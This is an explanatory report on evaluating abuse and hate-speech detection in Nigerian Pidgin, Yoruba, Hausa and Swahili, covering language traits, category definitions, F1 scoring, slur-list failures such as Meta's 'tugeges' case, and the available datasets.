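# How well abuse and harassment detection works in Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa, Swahili and other African languages

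## The languages, the kinds of abuse and the kinds of detector

Abuse detection software sorts messages into harmful and harmless ones. Social platforms use it to choose which posts to hide, remove or pass to a human reviewer, and chatbot companies use it to stop harmful requests and answers. Engineers built and tested most of these systems on English, but people write to each other and to chatbots in hundreds of other languages. Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili are four of the largest in Africa, and each is difficult for software in a different way.

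### Four languages

Nigerian Pidgin is an English-based creole that Nigerians use across ethnic lines, in markets, music, comedy and online argument. The number of speakers is uncertain. APiCS Online's *Datapoint Nigerian Pidgin/Size of speaker community* gives well over 75 million for 2010, while The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria’s Pidgin, most spoken language in Africa for 2025* reports 121 million, of whom only about 5 million have it as a first language. Some of the gap is due to growth, and some must come from the difficulty of counting speakers when nearly all of them learned it as a second language.

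Pidgin also has no agreed spelling. Linguists proposed one system in 2009 and another in 2021, but ordinary writers have adopted neither, and schools teach in English. In *Modeling Orthographic Variation Improves NLP Performance for Nigerian Pidgin*, Lin, Scholman and colleagues (2024) found that a Pidgin Bible uses the English spelling "because" 265 times and "bikos" 1,108 times. A collection of transcribed speech never uses "bikos", but does use "cause" and "cos". Writers swap letters that sound alike (carry, karry), shorten letter pairs (thing, tin), spell endings by ear (trouble, trobol) and drop silent letters (come, kom), often making several of these changes in one word. A program trained on only one spelling treats another as a new word. When Lin and colleagues added artificially respelled sentences and real text from other collections to a model's training data, its score on sentiment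 analysis (telling positive from negative text) rose by 2.1 points. That is a modest gain on a task related to abuse detection, so spelling is probably one of several difficulties.

Another complication is code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one message. Pidgin borrows many of its emotional words from Yoruba, and the boundary between the two languages is partly a matter of convention. Udeze and Voigt (2026), in *Language Choice in Nigerian Social Media Hate Speech*, labelled a Yoruba loanword as Pidgin when it appeared in a Pidgin sentence and as Yoruba when it appeared alone. The same insult can therefore appear in the training data for either language.

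About 50 million people speak Yoruba, mainly in south-western Nigeria, Benin and Togo. The language has three tones, which change the meaning of words. For example, *ó bẹ́* means "he jumped", *ó bẹ* means "he is forward" and *ó bẹ̀* means "he asks for pardon". Accents mark the tones and dots mark some of the vowels, but ordinary keyboards lack these signs, so many writers leave them out and all three sentences become "o be". Human readers can work out the meaning from context, but a detector that only matches words against a list cannot.

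Hausa has about 94 million speakers, about 58 million of them native, most of them in northern Nigeria and Niger. Its standard spelling leaves out tone and vowel length, so *daga* can mean "from" or "battle". People often type its special letters, such as ɓ, ɗ and ƙ, as plain b, d and k, and some writers use Arabic script.

Estimates of the number of Swahili speakers range from 40 million to 200 million. Only about 5 million are native speakers, since most people in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and eastern Congo learn it as a second language. Its spelling is regular, but it builds words by adding pieces to a root, so a search for *mjinga* (fool) misses *wajinga* (fools) and *ujinga* (foolishness). Young people in Nairobi also mix Swahili with English in a slang called Sheng, which has no standard form.

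Software often has to identify a post's language before it can judge the content, and it makes errors at this step too. In *AfriHate*, a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) report that existing language-identification tools are often inaccurate on African social media text, largely because posts mix languages and some languages are written in more than one script. They trained their own tool instead.

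### Abusive language, hate speech and gendered harassment

Abusive language is insulting or offensive text that does not attack someone for belonging to a group. Many datasets call it "offensive". The Pidgin question *Na which kain yeye pesin you be sef?*, roughly "What sort of useless person are you?", is a mild example. It insults one person without referring to their tribe, faith or sex.

Hate speech attacks a person or group for their identity. The United Nations definition, which Udeze and Voigt adopt, covers attacks and discriminatory language aimed at people "on the basis of who they are", including their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and other identity factors. "People from that tribe are all lazy" is a mild example. "You are lazy", said to a colleague, would only be abusive, because the distinction depends on the target rather than the strength of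 the words. Muhammad and colleagues also accept politics as a target. Their hate class includes a Yoruba tweet that calls everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party, unfortunate. Someone applying the UN list more strictly might have classed that tweet as abuse.

Gendered harassment means abuse, threats or exposure aimed at people because of their gender. The wider official term is technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV). Gendered harassment partly overlaps with the other two categories. For example, telling a woman who comments on an election to go back to the kitchen is mild gendered harassment and also hate speech under the UN definition. Posting a woman's phone number so that strangers will ring her at night is also gendered harassment, but the post may contain no hostile words for an insult detector to find.

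### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a keyword list. Software blocks or flags a post if any word in it appears on a stored list of slurs and insults. Lists are cheap and anyone can inspect them, but they ignore context. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, as Muhammad and colleagues found when their search for hateful Hausa tweets returned mostly harmless ones. The researchers connect keyword spotting with documented censorship in the Global South.

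A fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Developers then train it further on hand-labelled posts until it can score a new post for each class (neutral, abusive and hateful). The post gets the label with the highest score, or the operator sets a threshold above which a post counts as hateful. Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned four models built with African languages in mind, using five runs of 20 passes through the training tweets. Such models are small enough to check every post on a busy platform, but they need labelled examples, which are scarce in most African languages.

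Developers can prompt a general language model instead of training a classifier. The prompt contains definitions of the classes, the post and an instruction to label it. Zero-shot prompting uses only this, while few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples without changing the model. Muhammad and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and nine open models with no examples and then with 5, 10 and 20. They averaged the scores across five versions of the prompt, which is sensible because a change of wording can change the label. Prompting doesn't require training data but usually costs more per post, so it suits second opinions and small volumes better than a platform's whole traffic.

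These three kinds are used mostly on social platforms, as an early stage of moderation. The software removes some posts outright and sends others to a queue for human review, which also receives reports from users. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) reports that when the software cannot process a language, it flags less for review, and the platform falls back on user reports, images and sounds. Human reviewers may not understand the language either. Chamisa retells the account of Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya and whose queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and took it down if many people had reported it. His decisions therefore depended largely on user reports, and a crowd could presumably get a harmless video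 removed. Chamisa's company makes moderation tools for African languages and so has a commercial interest in this gap, but Tsegay's account first appeared in the *Christian Science Monitor*.

A guardrail model labels a user's message safe or unsafe before a chatbot answers it, and can check the answer in the same way before the user sees it. An unsafe label usually leads to a stock refusal. The task differs a little from that of a platform's classifier, because the worst requests are often polite. Someone can ask for help writing a message to frighten a former girlfriend without insulting anybody. Chatbots are also trained to refuse harmful requests, so such a request may be stopped by the check on the message, by the chatbot itself or by the check on the answer.

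### How to score a detector

Suppose native speakers label 1,000 posts and a classifier then labels the same posts. The counts below are invented, and the human labels are treated as correct, although annotators often disagree.

| Human label | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: abusive | Classifier: hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 740 | 50 | 10 | 800 |
| Abusive | 40 | 100 | 10 | 150 |
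| Hateful | 15 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 795 | 165 | 40 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are actually harmful. The classifier marked 40 posts as hateful and was right about 20, so its precision on hate is 20/40, or 0.50. Recall is the share of harmful posts that are flagged. The classifier caught 20 of the 50 truly hateful posts, so its recall on hate is 0.40. Low precision means over-flagging, or marking safe text as harmful, and low recall means missing harmful text. An operator can usually raise one by moving the threshold, but this lowers the other.

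F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. It is 0.44 for the hate class, 0.63 for the abusive class and 0.93 for the neutral class.

A single score for the whole classifier is an average of these three F1 scores, and it depends heavily on the kind of average. Macro F1 counts each class equally, which gives (0.93 + 0.63 + 0.44) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Weighted F1 counts each class by its size, so the 800 neutral posts dominate and the result is 0.86, even though the classifier missed 30 of the 50 hateful posts. A program that labelled every post neutral would catch no hateful posts but still get a weighted F1 of 0.71, compared with a macro F1 of 0.30.

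Macro F1 can also hide a failure on one class, so judging how well a model detects hate speech requires its F1 score for that class. One model that Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned on Yoruba had a macro F1 of 57 out of 100, but it scored 84 on abuse, 81 on neutral text and only 7 on hate.

A single F1 score also doesn't show whether a detector misses abuse or flags too many harmless posts. Udeze and Voigt tested a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets on 1,396 Instagram comments and measured 94.1% recall and 38.0% precision on hate, which gives an F1 of about 0.54. The classifier caught nearly all the hate in the sample, but about six in ten of the comments it labelled hateful were not. A classifier with the two percentages reversed would have the same F1 but would miss about six in ten hateful comments. The measured recall is probably too high, because Udeze and Voigt drew equal numbers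 of comments from each class the classifier had predicted, and such a sample is likely to contain too little of the hate that it labelled neutral. Precision falls when abuse is rare, as it is in ordinary traffic.

Average precision does not need a threshold. To calculate it, researchers sort the posts by the model's hate score, highest first, note the precision so far at each truly hateful post, and average those values. If a list of five has its two hateful posts in first and third place, the values are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. If the same two posts are in fourth and fifth place, it drops to 0.33. The measure suits rare classes because the many harmless posts at the bottom of the list do not affect it.

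### What carries over from English

A model trained mostly on English usually has some ability in other languages, through what is called cross-language transfer. Developers train multilingual models on text in many languages at once, typically by hiding words and adjusting the model until it predicts them. The languages share one set of parameters and one vocabulary of word fragments, so sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar internal representations, which are long lists of numbers, even when the sentences are in different languages. Fine-tuning on English insults trains the model to separate the representations of insults from those of other text, so it may also classify a Swahili insult correctly even if the fine-tuning data included no Swahili.

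Pidgin has an extra advantage because much of its vocabulary is English, but the overlap can also mislead. In *I go chook you* ("I will stab you"), the threat is in *chook*, the only word that isn't ordinary English.

How well a model transfers to a new language depends partly on its pre-training. AfroXLMR, a multilingual model adapted to African languages, had no Twi or Tigrinya in its pre-training. After fine-tuning on labelled tweets in each language, it still scored 77 on Twi and 75 on Tigrinya in tests by Muhammad and colleagues, against 77 and 76 for a sister model pre-trained on both. Tigrinya shares a script with Amharic, which may have helped. An unfamiliar script is a bigger obstacle. AfriBERTa, whose pre-training contained no Arabic script, scored 68 on Moroccan Arabic, where AfroXLMR scored 80. It scored only 30 on Algerian Arabic, but the training set there had just 716 tweets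 and another model scored even lower, so the script cannot be the whole explanation.

Labelled examples in one language can also help or hurt detection in another. When Muhammad and colleagues trained one model on all 15 languages together instead of one model per language, F1 on hate rose from 27 to 56 in Algerian Arabic, from 69 to 80 in isiZulu and from 7 to 12 in Yoruba, but fell from 80 to 73 in Hausa. These are single runs, so small differences mean little. It is plausible, though, that examples from other languages help most where a language has few of its own, and can reduce accuracy where its own examples already trained the model well. All of these models also had some labelled data in the language they were tested on, which a tool trained only on English does not.

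A language's distance from English is a poor guide to how well detection works. Udeze and Voigt trained a classifier on tweets mainly in English, yet on Instagram comments it detected hate best in Pidgin, with an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for mixtures of Pidgin and English and 0.57 for English. They had expected Pidgin to explain the classifier's trouble on Instagram. They suggest that people insult each other more directly in Pidgin, in ways closer to the patterns in the training tweets, while hostile English on Instagram is more roundabout. They did not test this explanation separately.

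## Setting the categories and the slur lists

An evaluator first has to define abuse, because people label the posts using that definition and every detector is scored against their labels. If the definition changes, the scores change too, even when the detector and the posts stay the same.

### Three ways to define abuse

For AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues asked annotators to mark each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. For hateful tweets, annotators also chose one or more of six targets: ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion and other. Abusive tweets have no target label, because many insults are generic or aimed at one individual.

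This scheme is quick to apply and gives 15 languages the same classes, but the hate class contains different material in each. About 70% of the hateful Swahili tweets target ethnicity (2,799 of 3,974), while about 86% of the hateful tweets in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, target politics (1,096 of 1,268). A model's scores on the two languages therefore measure performance on rather different tasks. If the definition of hate left out political affiliation, most of the hateful Kinyarwanda tweets might be relabelled as abusive or neutral. The target counts also have gaps. The Hausa counts add up to 72, although the collection contains 343 hateful Hausa tweets.

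The boundary between hate and abuse can be hard to draw. One Pidgin tweet in the collection taunts someone about Biafra, the breakaway state that some people in south-eastern Nigeria want, and calls them a senseless fool. Muhammad and colleagues class it as abusive, but Udeze and Voigt might have classed it as hateful, because they include Biafra supporters among the groups that hate speech targets.

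Udeze and Voigt also start from three classes, but they record more detail. They name particular groups, such as Hausa, Igbo, Fulani, Muslims and women, where AfriHate has only broad attributes. A score for "ethnicity" can't reveal a detector that catches attacks on Igbo people and misses attacks on Hausa people, but separate scores for each group can. They also label the type of hate:

- **Insult** gives a group a bad characteristic, such as stupidity or laziness.
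- **Dehumanization** equates its members with something less than human, such as rats.
- **Demonization** presents the group as a threat to others' existence, like a monster or a disease.
- **Incitement** calls for harm to the group.

A post can have several types and several targets. The types are useful because a moderator would normally want to see a call for violence before an insult. Insults were the most common type on both Twitter and Instagram, so a detector could get a good overall score on this data and still miss most incitement.

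The extra detail gives annotators more room to disagree. Udeze and Voigt measured agreement between annotators only for the three classes, so it is unclear how consistently two people would apply the types. Some of the labels in their published examples look debatable. A tweet that calls northerners greedy, selfish and corrupt appears under demonization, though it fits the definition of an insult at least as well. A comment that a Yoruba president was the worst ever appears as an insult to Yoruba people, but another annotator might have read it as criticism of a politician.

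The remaining option is a written policy, a set of rules with definitions and exceptions that the annotator or the model must apply to each post. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), for example, defines a slur as an inherently offensive word that people use as an insult for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity or religion. It permits uses such as condemning the slur, reporting on it, applying it to oneself and using the word in another sense. A language model can receive rules like these in its prompt, and some chatbot guardrails work this way. The operator can change the policy without collecting new training data.

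Small differences in a prompt's wording can change the result. Of the five prompts that Muhammad and colleagues gave to language models, only one names political affiliation as a ground for hate. The other four name race, religion, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, then add "other characteristics". These four leave it unclear whether an attack on a party's supporters counts as hateful, while the human annotators had politics on their list of targets. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from this mismatch, particularly in Kinyarwanda. Averaging the scores over the prompts hides the size of the effect.

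AfriHate would label the sentence "People from that tribe are rats" as hateful, with ethnicity as the target. Udeze and Voigt would also record the name of the tribe and the type of hate, which is dehumanization. Meta's rule on slurs alone would probably allow the sentence, because "rats" is not a slur for any group, and a moderator would need a broader rule against attacks on ethnic groups to remove it. For most tests of a classifier, the three classes with named target groups are probably the best starting point, and the types of hate could be added for a smaller sample. To test whether a platform enforces its own rules, an evaluator has to use that platform's policy.

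### Why slur lists fail in both directions

A slur list turns a definition into particular words. Muhammad and colleagues compiled such lists to help them find tweets for AfriHate. The lists vary widely in size:

| Language | Hate terms | Abusive terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23 | 26 |
| Hausa | 36 | 149 |
| Yoruba | 68 | 109 |
| Swahili | 24 | 12 |

The Kinyarwanda list has 626 terms, about 17 times as many as the Swahili one, although far more people speak Swahili. A list's length probably depends more on how its compilers worked than on how much abuse the language contains.

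To extend the lists, Muhammad and colleagues asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial words. The team also contacted social media influencers, who brought in a wider vocabulary by asking their many followers to enter words in an anonymous form. The team added terms from two existing lexicons, and native speakers then checked the results. The team describes this crowdsourcing for languages such as Pidgin and Hausa, where a first pass had found few hateful tweets. It is less clear how much of it they did for Yoruba and Swahili.

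A keyword list can miss most hate speech, because hateful posts often contain no listed word. For *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) chose 89 hate-related keywords and 45 names for communities often targeted in Nigeria. Their annotators then labelled about 30,000 randomly drawn Nigerian tweets, and about 94% of the hateful ones contained none of the keywords. The sample had only about 48 hateful tweets, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, but even allowing for that, the keywords would have missed the great majority. A longer list would have caught more. In one example, the writer declares a growing hatred of northern people without using a slur.

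The keyword list catches about one in sixteen hateful tweets in the random sample, but a test on the tweets that researchers gathered with the same keywords would suggest that it catches more than nine in ten. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in that sample lacked a keyword.

Fixed lists also miss new slurs and deliberate misspellings. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on how hate vocabulary changes over time, describes both weaknesses. The problem is worse in Pidgin because its spelling varies, so even a writer who isn't trying to evade a filter may not use the listed form.

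Lists also flag harmless posts. *HALTT* cites social media research in which keyword matching had false-positive rates as high as 76% when separating hate from other offensive language. In Nigeria, *aboki* ("friend" in the north, sometimes an insult in the south) would cause this kind of error. Restricting the entry to posts from the south wouldn't solve the problem, because a Hausa speaker in Lagos may still use the word to greet a friend. Udeze and Voigt quote a tweet demanding that "abokis" in the south be sent back to the north. That demand makes the tweet hateful, and it would be just as hateful if the writer had used "Hausas" instead.

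Swahili has a similar problem across a national border. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) gives the example of *shoga*, which can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. People who check the software's matches may not correct the error, because the moderation companies in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to review Swahili posts from the whole region. One former moderator told Elswah that the colleague who checked the quality of decisions was also Kenyan. When unsure about a Tanzanian post, the moderator had to decide anyway and lost marks if the decision was wrong. Elswah interviewed 23 people and did not measure how often such mistakes happened.

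Separate slur lists for each language can also miss insults in mixed-language posts. If software identifies a sentence as Pidgin and searches only the Pidgin list, it will miss a Yoruba insult that is only on the Yoruba list. Meta tries to avoid this by having its review software highlight a slur from another region's list when it appears in a post written mainly in a different language. This should catch more borrowed insults, but it could also flag a word that is friendly in one country because it is an insult in another.

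### The Kenyan slur decision

Meta's treatment of the Kenyan word *tugeges* shows how a list can suppress political speech. In February 2025 a Facebook user posted about Rigathi Gachagua, Kenya's former deputy president, who was supporting Raila Odinga's bid to chair the African Union. Gachagua is from the Kikuyu ethnic group and Odinga is from the Luo, and the post suggested that Gachagua wanted to become more popular with Luos. Another user commented that the endorsement was meant for "tugeges", a mocking reference to Gachagua's supporters. Meta's software detected the word, removed the comment and put a strike on the commenter's account. After a human moderator rejected the commenter's appeal, the commenter went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

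Meta had put the word on its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024, after Kenyans used it widely during the 2022 election. The company took it to mean "retarded Kikuyu". The word comes from the Kikuyu language, in which a related verb means to stare in puzzlement. Meta's published process requires staff to examine at least 50 posts containing a term before listing it, and to audit the lists once a year. If a reviewer lacks context and no permitted use applies, Meta leans towards treating a listed term as a violation.

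In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of the comment in December 2025. The Board accepted that the word could have qualified as a slur in 2022, but many Kenyans had since come to use it for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty, whatever their ethnicity. It concluded that the word should not have been on Meta's slur list when the comment appeared, and arguably should not have been added at all.

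There was some evidence on the other side. In June 2024 Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the state body that monitors ethnic hate speech, warned people not to use the word about political opponents because it was hurtful and dehumanizing, though it did not include the word in its own hate speech lexicon. Ethnic incitement had also contributed to violence that killed about 1,200 people after an earlier election. The Board therefore understood why Meta was using automated removal well before the 2027 vote, but urged caution because such systems can remove too much.

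Meta took the word off the list in mid-2025, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment on 23 July. By then five months had passed and the African Union election was long over. In the Oversight Board's *The Most Important Thing Was to Show That Systems Within Platforms Actually Work* (2026), Angela Minayo of the free-expression group Article 19 argues that a person should review complex political speech before a platform removes it. Human review would help only if the reviewer could question the list. In this case, the moderator who handled the appeal applied the same list as the software and reached the same result.

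The Oversight Board recommended that Meta give users a chance to correct a post that may break its hateful conduct rule, similar to a warning at the time of posting. It also repeated an earlier recommendation that Meta consult affected groups and civil society when it audits its slur lists.

Meta says in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025, updated February 2026) that it has already fully implemented the recommendation on warnings. It points to a short course that lets users erase a first strike, and to Instagram notices that invite people to delete a comment after somebody reports it. More than 80% of the users who started the course finished it. However, both measures come after the post has appeared, and the course comes after Meta has removed it. The completion rate also doesn't show whether users can save a legitimate post when a term is on the slur list by mistake.

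### One definition or many

There are good reasons to use a single definition in every country, although the Kenyan case might suggest that each should have its own rules. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports several from company representatives, who said that a global policy treats posts about the same event alike in every country, works for billions of posts and leaves governments less room to demand exceptions. Moderators also said that one set of rules was easier to learn. A shared definition also helps evaluators by making scores in different languages more comparable.

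A platform's policy can leave out forms of abuse that its writers don't know about. Tamil users told Elswah and colleagues that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American policies did not mention caste. An evaluation based on such a policy would count a detector as correct every time it let one of these posts through. Translating the policy doesn't fix this. Moderators working in Quechua, a group of indigenous languages in South America, received rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, with examples of offensive speech that were irrelevant in Quechua.

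TikTok adapts some of its rules to each country. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that it allows videos of khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, from Kenya but removes those from Tanzania. Local rules can reflect what words and customs mean to the people who use them, but moderators often forgot which rules applied in which country. A more serious problem is that local norms may exclude the people who challenge them, including women's rights campaigners and LGBTQ+ people. An evaluator who takes the majority's view of what is offensive could count a campaigner's post as abuse and the insults in reply as normal.

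JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, has people from each country review that country's posts. A member of its team told Elswah that knowing the local context helps the site refuse government demands to remove content. Digital rights activists praised its moderation, though Elswah gives no error rates. The site has about three million daily users and relies heavily on human reviewers, an approach that would be expensive on a much larger platform.

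A reasonable compromise is to keep one general definition but let speakers from each country decide which words meet it. In the *tugeges* case, the Board found Meta's rule on slurs clear enough, and the mistake was deciding that this word still met it. Speakers would also need to review the words more than once a year around elections, when meanings can change quickly. The definition itself may need local additions, as with caste. An evaluator can add local target groups to the shared classes and report the scores with and without them, so readers can see how much the definition affects the result.

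## Finding text to test on

With the categories settled, an evaluator needs posts to label. People write a great deal in African languages, though researchers often call them "low-resource". Tonneau and colleagues collected 2.2 billion tweets from accounts with a location in Nigeria. In a sample of 500 tweets, about 1% were in Hausa and 1% in Yoruba, which would mean very roughly 20 million in each language. But researchers lack text that they can find, identify and share, with enough abuse in it to measure a detector's errors.

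### How AfriHate collected its tweets

AfriHate's tweets date from 2012 to 2023. Muhammad and colleagues had free academic access to Twitter (now X) and could download up to 10 million tweets a month. Twitter's interface for researchers could select tweets by language, but Amharic and Tigrinya were the only African languages it supported.

The team instead searched for the terms on its slur lists, and for hashtags, account names, locations and stopwords (very common words such as "and" or "the"). These searches also returned tweets in the wrong language, because people in the same city post in several languages and one hashtag or insult can appear in all of them.

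The team then sorted the tweets by language with its own tool. This was AfroXLMR, trained further on text in 511 languages and fine-tuned on tweets whose language was known. Annotators marked any remaining tweets in the wrong language, and the team left these out, although it acknowledges that some may have been missed.

Code-mixed text is hard to sort by language because a tweet that is half Yoruba and half English has no single correct label. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in harmful content and language technology, six of whom work on Swahili. They learned that open-source scraping tools often classify mixed posts as English because both languages use the Latin alphabet. A Swahili test set collected with such a tool will contain unusually pure Swahili and leave out the mixed posts that many young Kenyans write.

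When cleaning their data, Muhammad and colleagues removed retweets, duplicates and tweets of fewer than three words, and converted Latin-script tweets to lower case. These steps are common, but the three-word minimum excludes replies that consist of a single slur, and lowercasing erases the capital letters that people use for shouting.

The team added a pre-selection step for Hausa and Pidgin because a pilot sample in Hausa was mostly neutral and one in Pidgin had few hateful tweets. Annotators picked tweets that looked hateful or abusive from a new pool, and several people then labelled the picks. Pre-selection saves a lot of labelling, but people who skim tweets probably notice open insults more easily than veiled ones, so a detector may look better on the resulting test set than it would on ordinary abuse. The team did not pre-select tweets for Yoruba or Swahili.

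AfriHate also reuses older datasets. For Pidgin, it adds tweets from NaijaHate, with new labels for those that NaijaHate classed as hateful or offensive. For Swahili, it takes tweets from a sentiment collection, a misinformation dataset and a hate speech dataset. If a detector was trained on NaijaHate, its training data may include some of AfriHate's Pidgin test tweets, which would make its score too high. An evaluator who uses both datasets should first remove the duplicates.

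The final counts differ greatly between the four languages:

| Language | Hateful | Abusive | Neutral | Total | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 5,238 | 4,184 | 10,599 | 11.1% |
| Hausa | 343 | 2,336 | 3,965 | 6,644 | 5.2% |
| Yoruba | 150 | 2,655 | 2,074 | 4,879 | 3.1% |
| Swahili | 3,974 | 7,708 | 9,410 | 21,092 | 18.8% |

The shares in the last column depend mostly on how each team searched for text, so the sixfold difference between Swahili and Yoruba doesn't mean that Swahili speakers are more hateful. The share is far lower in ordinary Nigerian traffic, at about 0.16% of the random sample that Tonneau and colleagues labelled.

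The Yoruba hate class has too few tweets for both training and testing. Muhammad and colleagues put at least 100 tweets of each class in every test set, which leaves at most 50 hateful Yoruba tweets for training and tuning. This probably explains much of why their fine-tuned model scored 7 out of 100 on Yoruba hate. A test with 100 hateful tweets is also imprecise. If a detector caught 50 of them, its true recall could plausibly be from 40% to 60%.

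Other researchers can't repeat this collection on the same terms, because Twitter has ended free academic access. Shahid and colleagues report that X, Meta and Reddit have blocked scrapers and restricted access to their data, and that Meta has shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public Facebook posts. TikTok offers its research interface only to researchers in the United States and Europe. Specialists inside the companies told Shahid and colleagues that they could get such data easily.

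Without new data, test sets go out of date. A professor in Tanzania told Shahid and colleagues that people spread ethnic hatred with the Swahili word *madoadoa* (spots) around Kenya's 2007 election, but in 2022 they used *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), which came from a popular song. The professor had no access to posts from either period. A detector tested only on old tweets could score well and still miss the words people use in the next election.

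### Other public datasets

Many datasets that are supposed to cover Nigerian or Kenyan languages are mostly in English. *EkoHate* (Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,398 labelled tweets from the pages of three candidates for governor of Lagos. About 63% are in English, 26% mix languages, 7% are in Pidgin and only 3.5%, or 120 tweets, are in Yoruba. The test set has a fifth of the tweets, so about 24 of those in it are in Yoruba. A classifier got a perfect F1 of 100 at separating normal from offensive tweets among these 24, and Ilevbare and colleagues suggest this may be due to chance.

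HERDPhobia, a dataset on hatred of Fulani herders, is even more English. *HausaHate* (Vargas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1.8% of HERDPhobia is in Hausa and 1% in Pidgin, which would be about 110 and 60 of its roughly 6,000 tweets. *PolitiKweli* (2023), the Kenyan misinformation dataset that AfriHate reused, has 22,957 English texts, 6,345 that mix Swahili and English, and only 211 in Swahili alone. Even NaijaHate's random sample of 30,000 tweets is too small for Hausa or Yoruba. It should contain about 300 tweets in each, and at the average rate of hate these would include less than one hateful tweet.

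*A Multilingual Dataset for Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection* (Aliyu, Wajiga and Murtala, 2024) presents tweets in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, found by searching Twitter for offensive and hateful words. Members of the public suggested the words and three linguists checked them. The team downloaded 5,000 tweets per language and kept about 4,000 of each after cleaning and labelling. Very few were hateful, so the dataset is more useful for testing the detection of insults than of hate speech.

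Elections are the other common source. Ombui, Muchemi and Wagacha (2021), in *Building and Annotating a Codeswitched Hate Speech Corpora*, collected about 400,000 tweets from around the time of Kenya's two presidential votes in 2017 and randomly selected about 51,000 to label. Some are in Swahili, and many mix it with English or other Kenyan languages. HSCodeMix, a Nigerian dataset of mixed-language tweets, covers the EndSARS protests against police violence and the 2023 election. These datasets focus on political hatred, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a system can detect insults between classmates or harassment of women.

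Less data is available from platforms other than X. Vargas and colleagues collected 2,000 Hausa comments posted on Facebook pages in 2021 and 2022. Facebook restricted their automated access before they finished, so they copied the last 636 by hand. They share only the comments' ID numbers, on request, and other researchers have to retrieve the text through Meta. Researchers can't retrieve comments that users or moderators have since deleted, which were presumably hateful more often than the rest. Udeze and Voigt's 1,396 Instagram comments are another Nigerian source.

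*Kiswahili Hate speech dataset* (Lisalitsa, 2026) describes 6,451 Swahili posts and comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, mostly about Kenyan politics and other sensitive subjects. About 4,285 are neutral, 1,565 offensive and 601 hateful. The posts come from searches on contentious topics, so the true share of hate on social media is probably much lower, although Lisalitsa writes that the imbalance is realistic. Simple baseline classifiers reached about 69% accuracy, only slightly more than the 66% from labelling everything neutral. The instructions for rebuilding the dataset rely on a Swahili language filter on X, but Muhammad and colleagues found that Twitter did not support one, so it would be worth checking a sample of the results by hand.

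*Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) describes a dataset that combines examples from native speakers with human translations of an English dataset.

The table lists the main datasets besides AfriHate that cover at least one of the four languages.

| Dataset | Languages | Source and size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaHate, Tonneau and colleagues | Mostly English; some Pidgin, Hausa, Yoruba | 35,976 tweets | Hateful, offensive, neutral; target group |
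| EkoHate, Ilevbare and colleagues | English, Pidgin, Yoruba, mixed | 3,398 tweets | Normal, abusive, hateful, contempt |
| HERDPhobia | English; a little Hausa and Pidgin | About 6,000 tweets | Hate, not hate, indeterminate |
| Aliyu and colleagues | Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo | 4,467, 4,042 and 3,856 tweets | Offensive, hate, neither |
| HausaHate, Vargas and colleagues | Hausa | 2,000 Facebook comments | Offensive or not; target race, gender or none |
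| Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse | Hausa | Survey examples and translated English texts | Sexist, not sexist |
| Ombui and colleagues | English, Swahili, mixed | About 51,000 tweets | Hate speech, offensive, neither |
| KHS-2026, Lisalitsa | Swahili | 6,451 items from X, Facebook and YouTube | Neutral, offensive, hate speech |

The datasets' labels don't match exactly. "Contempt" in EkoHate covers strong dislike in a neutral tone, such as telling a governor "You will still be voted out of office sir." That tweet would count as neutral under most other schemes. HausaHate includes religion and ethnicity under "race". An evaluator who wants to merge datasets should relabel at least a sample of each under one definition.

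### Ways to get more text

Keyword search takes the least work, but it misses abuse that contains none of the listed words, and the choice of words can determine which kinds of abuse it finds. Vargas and colleagues searched Facebook for terms such as "fulani" and "terrorist". Of the 678 offensive comments in their dataset, 391 attacked people for their race, ethnicity or religion and 65 for their gender. They conclude that work in West Africa should concentrate on racist comments. But the search terms could have produced much of that difference, so the counts are poor evidence that gendered abuse is less common.

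Searching by account has a similar drawback. Ombui and colleagues collected tweets from politicians and bloggers known for hateful posts, as well as tweets with phrases such as "All [ethnic group] are". If the same accounts appear in the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by learning how a few people write.

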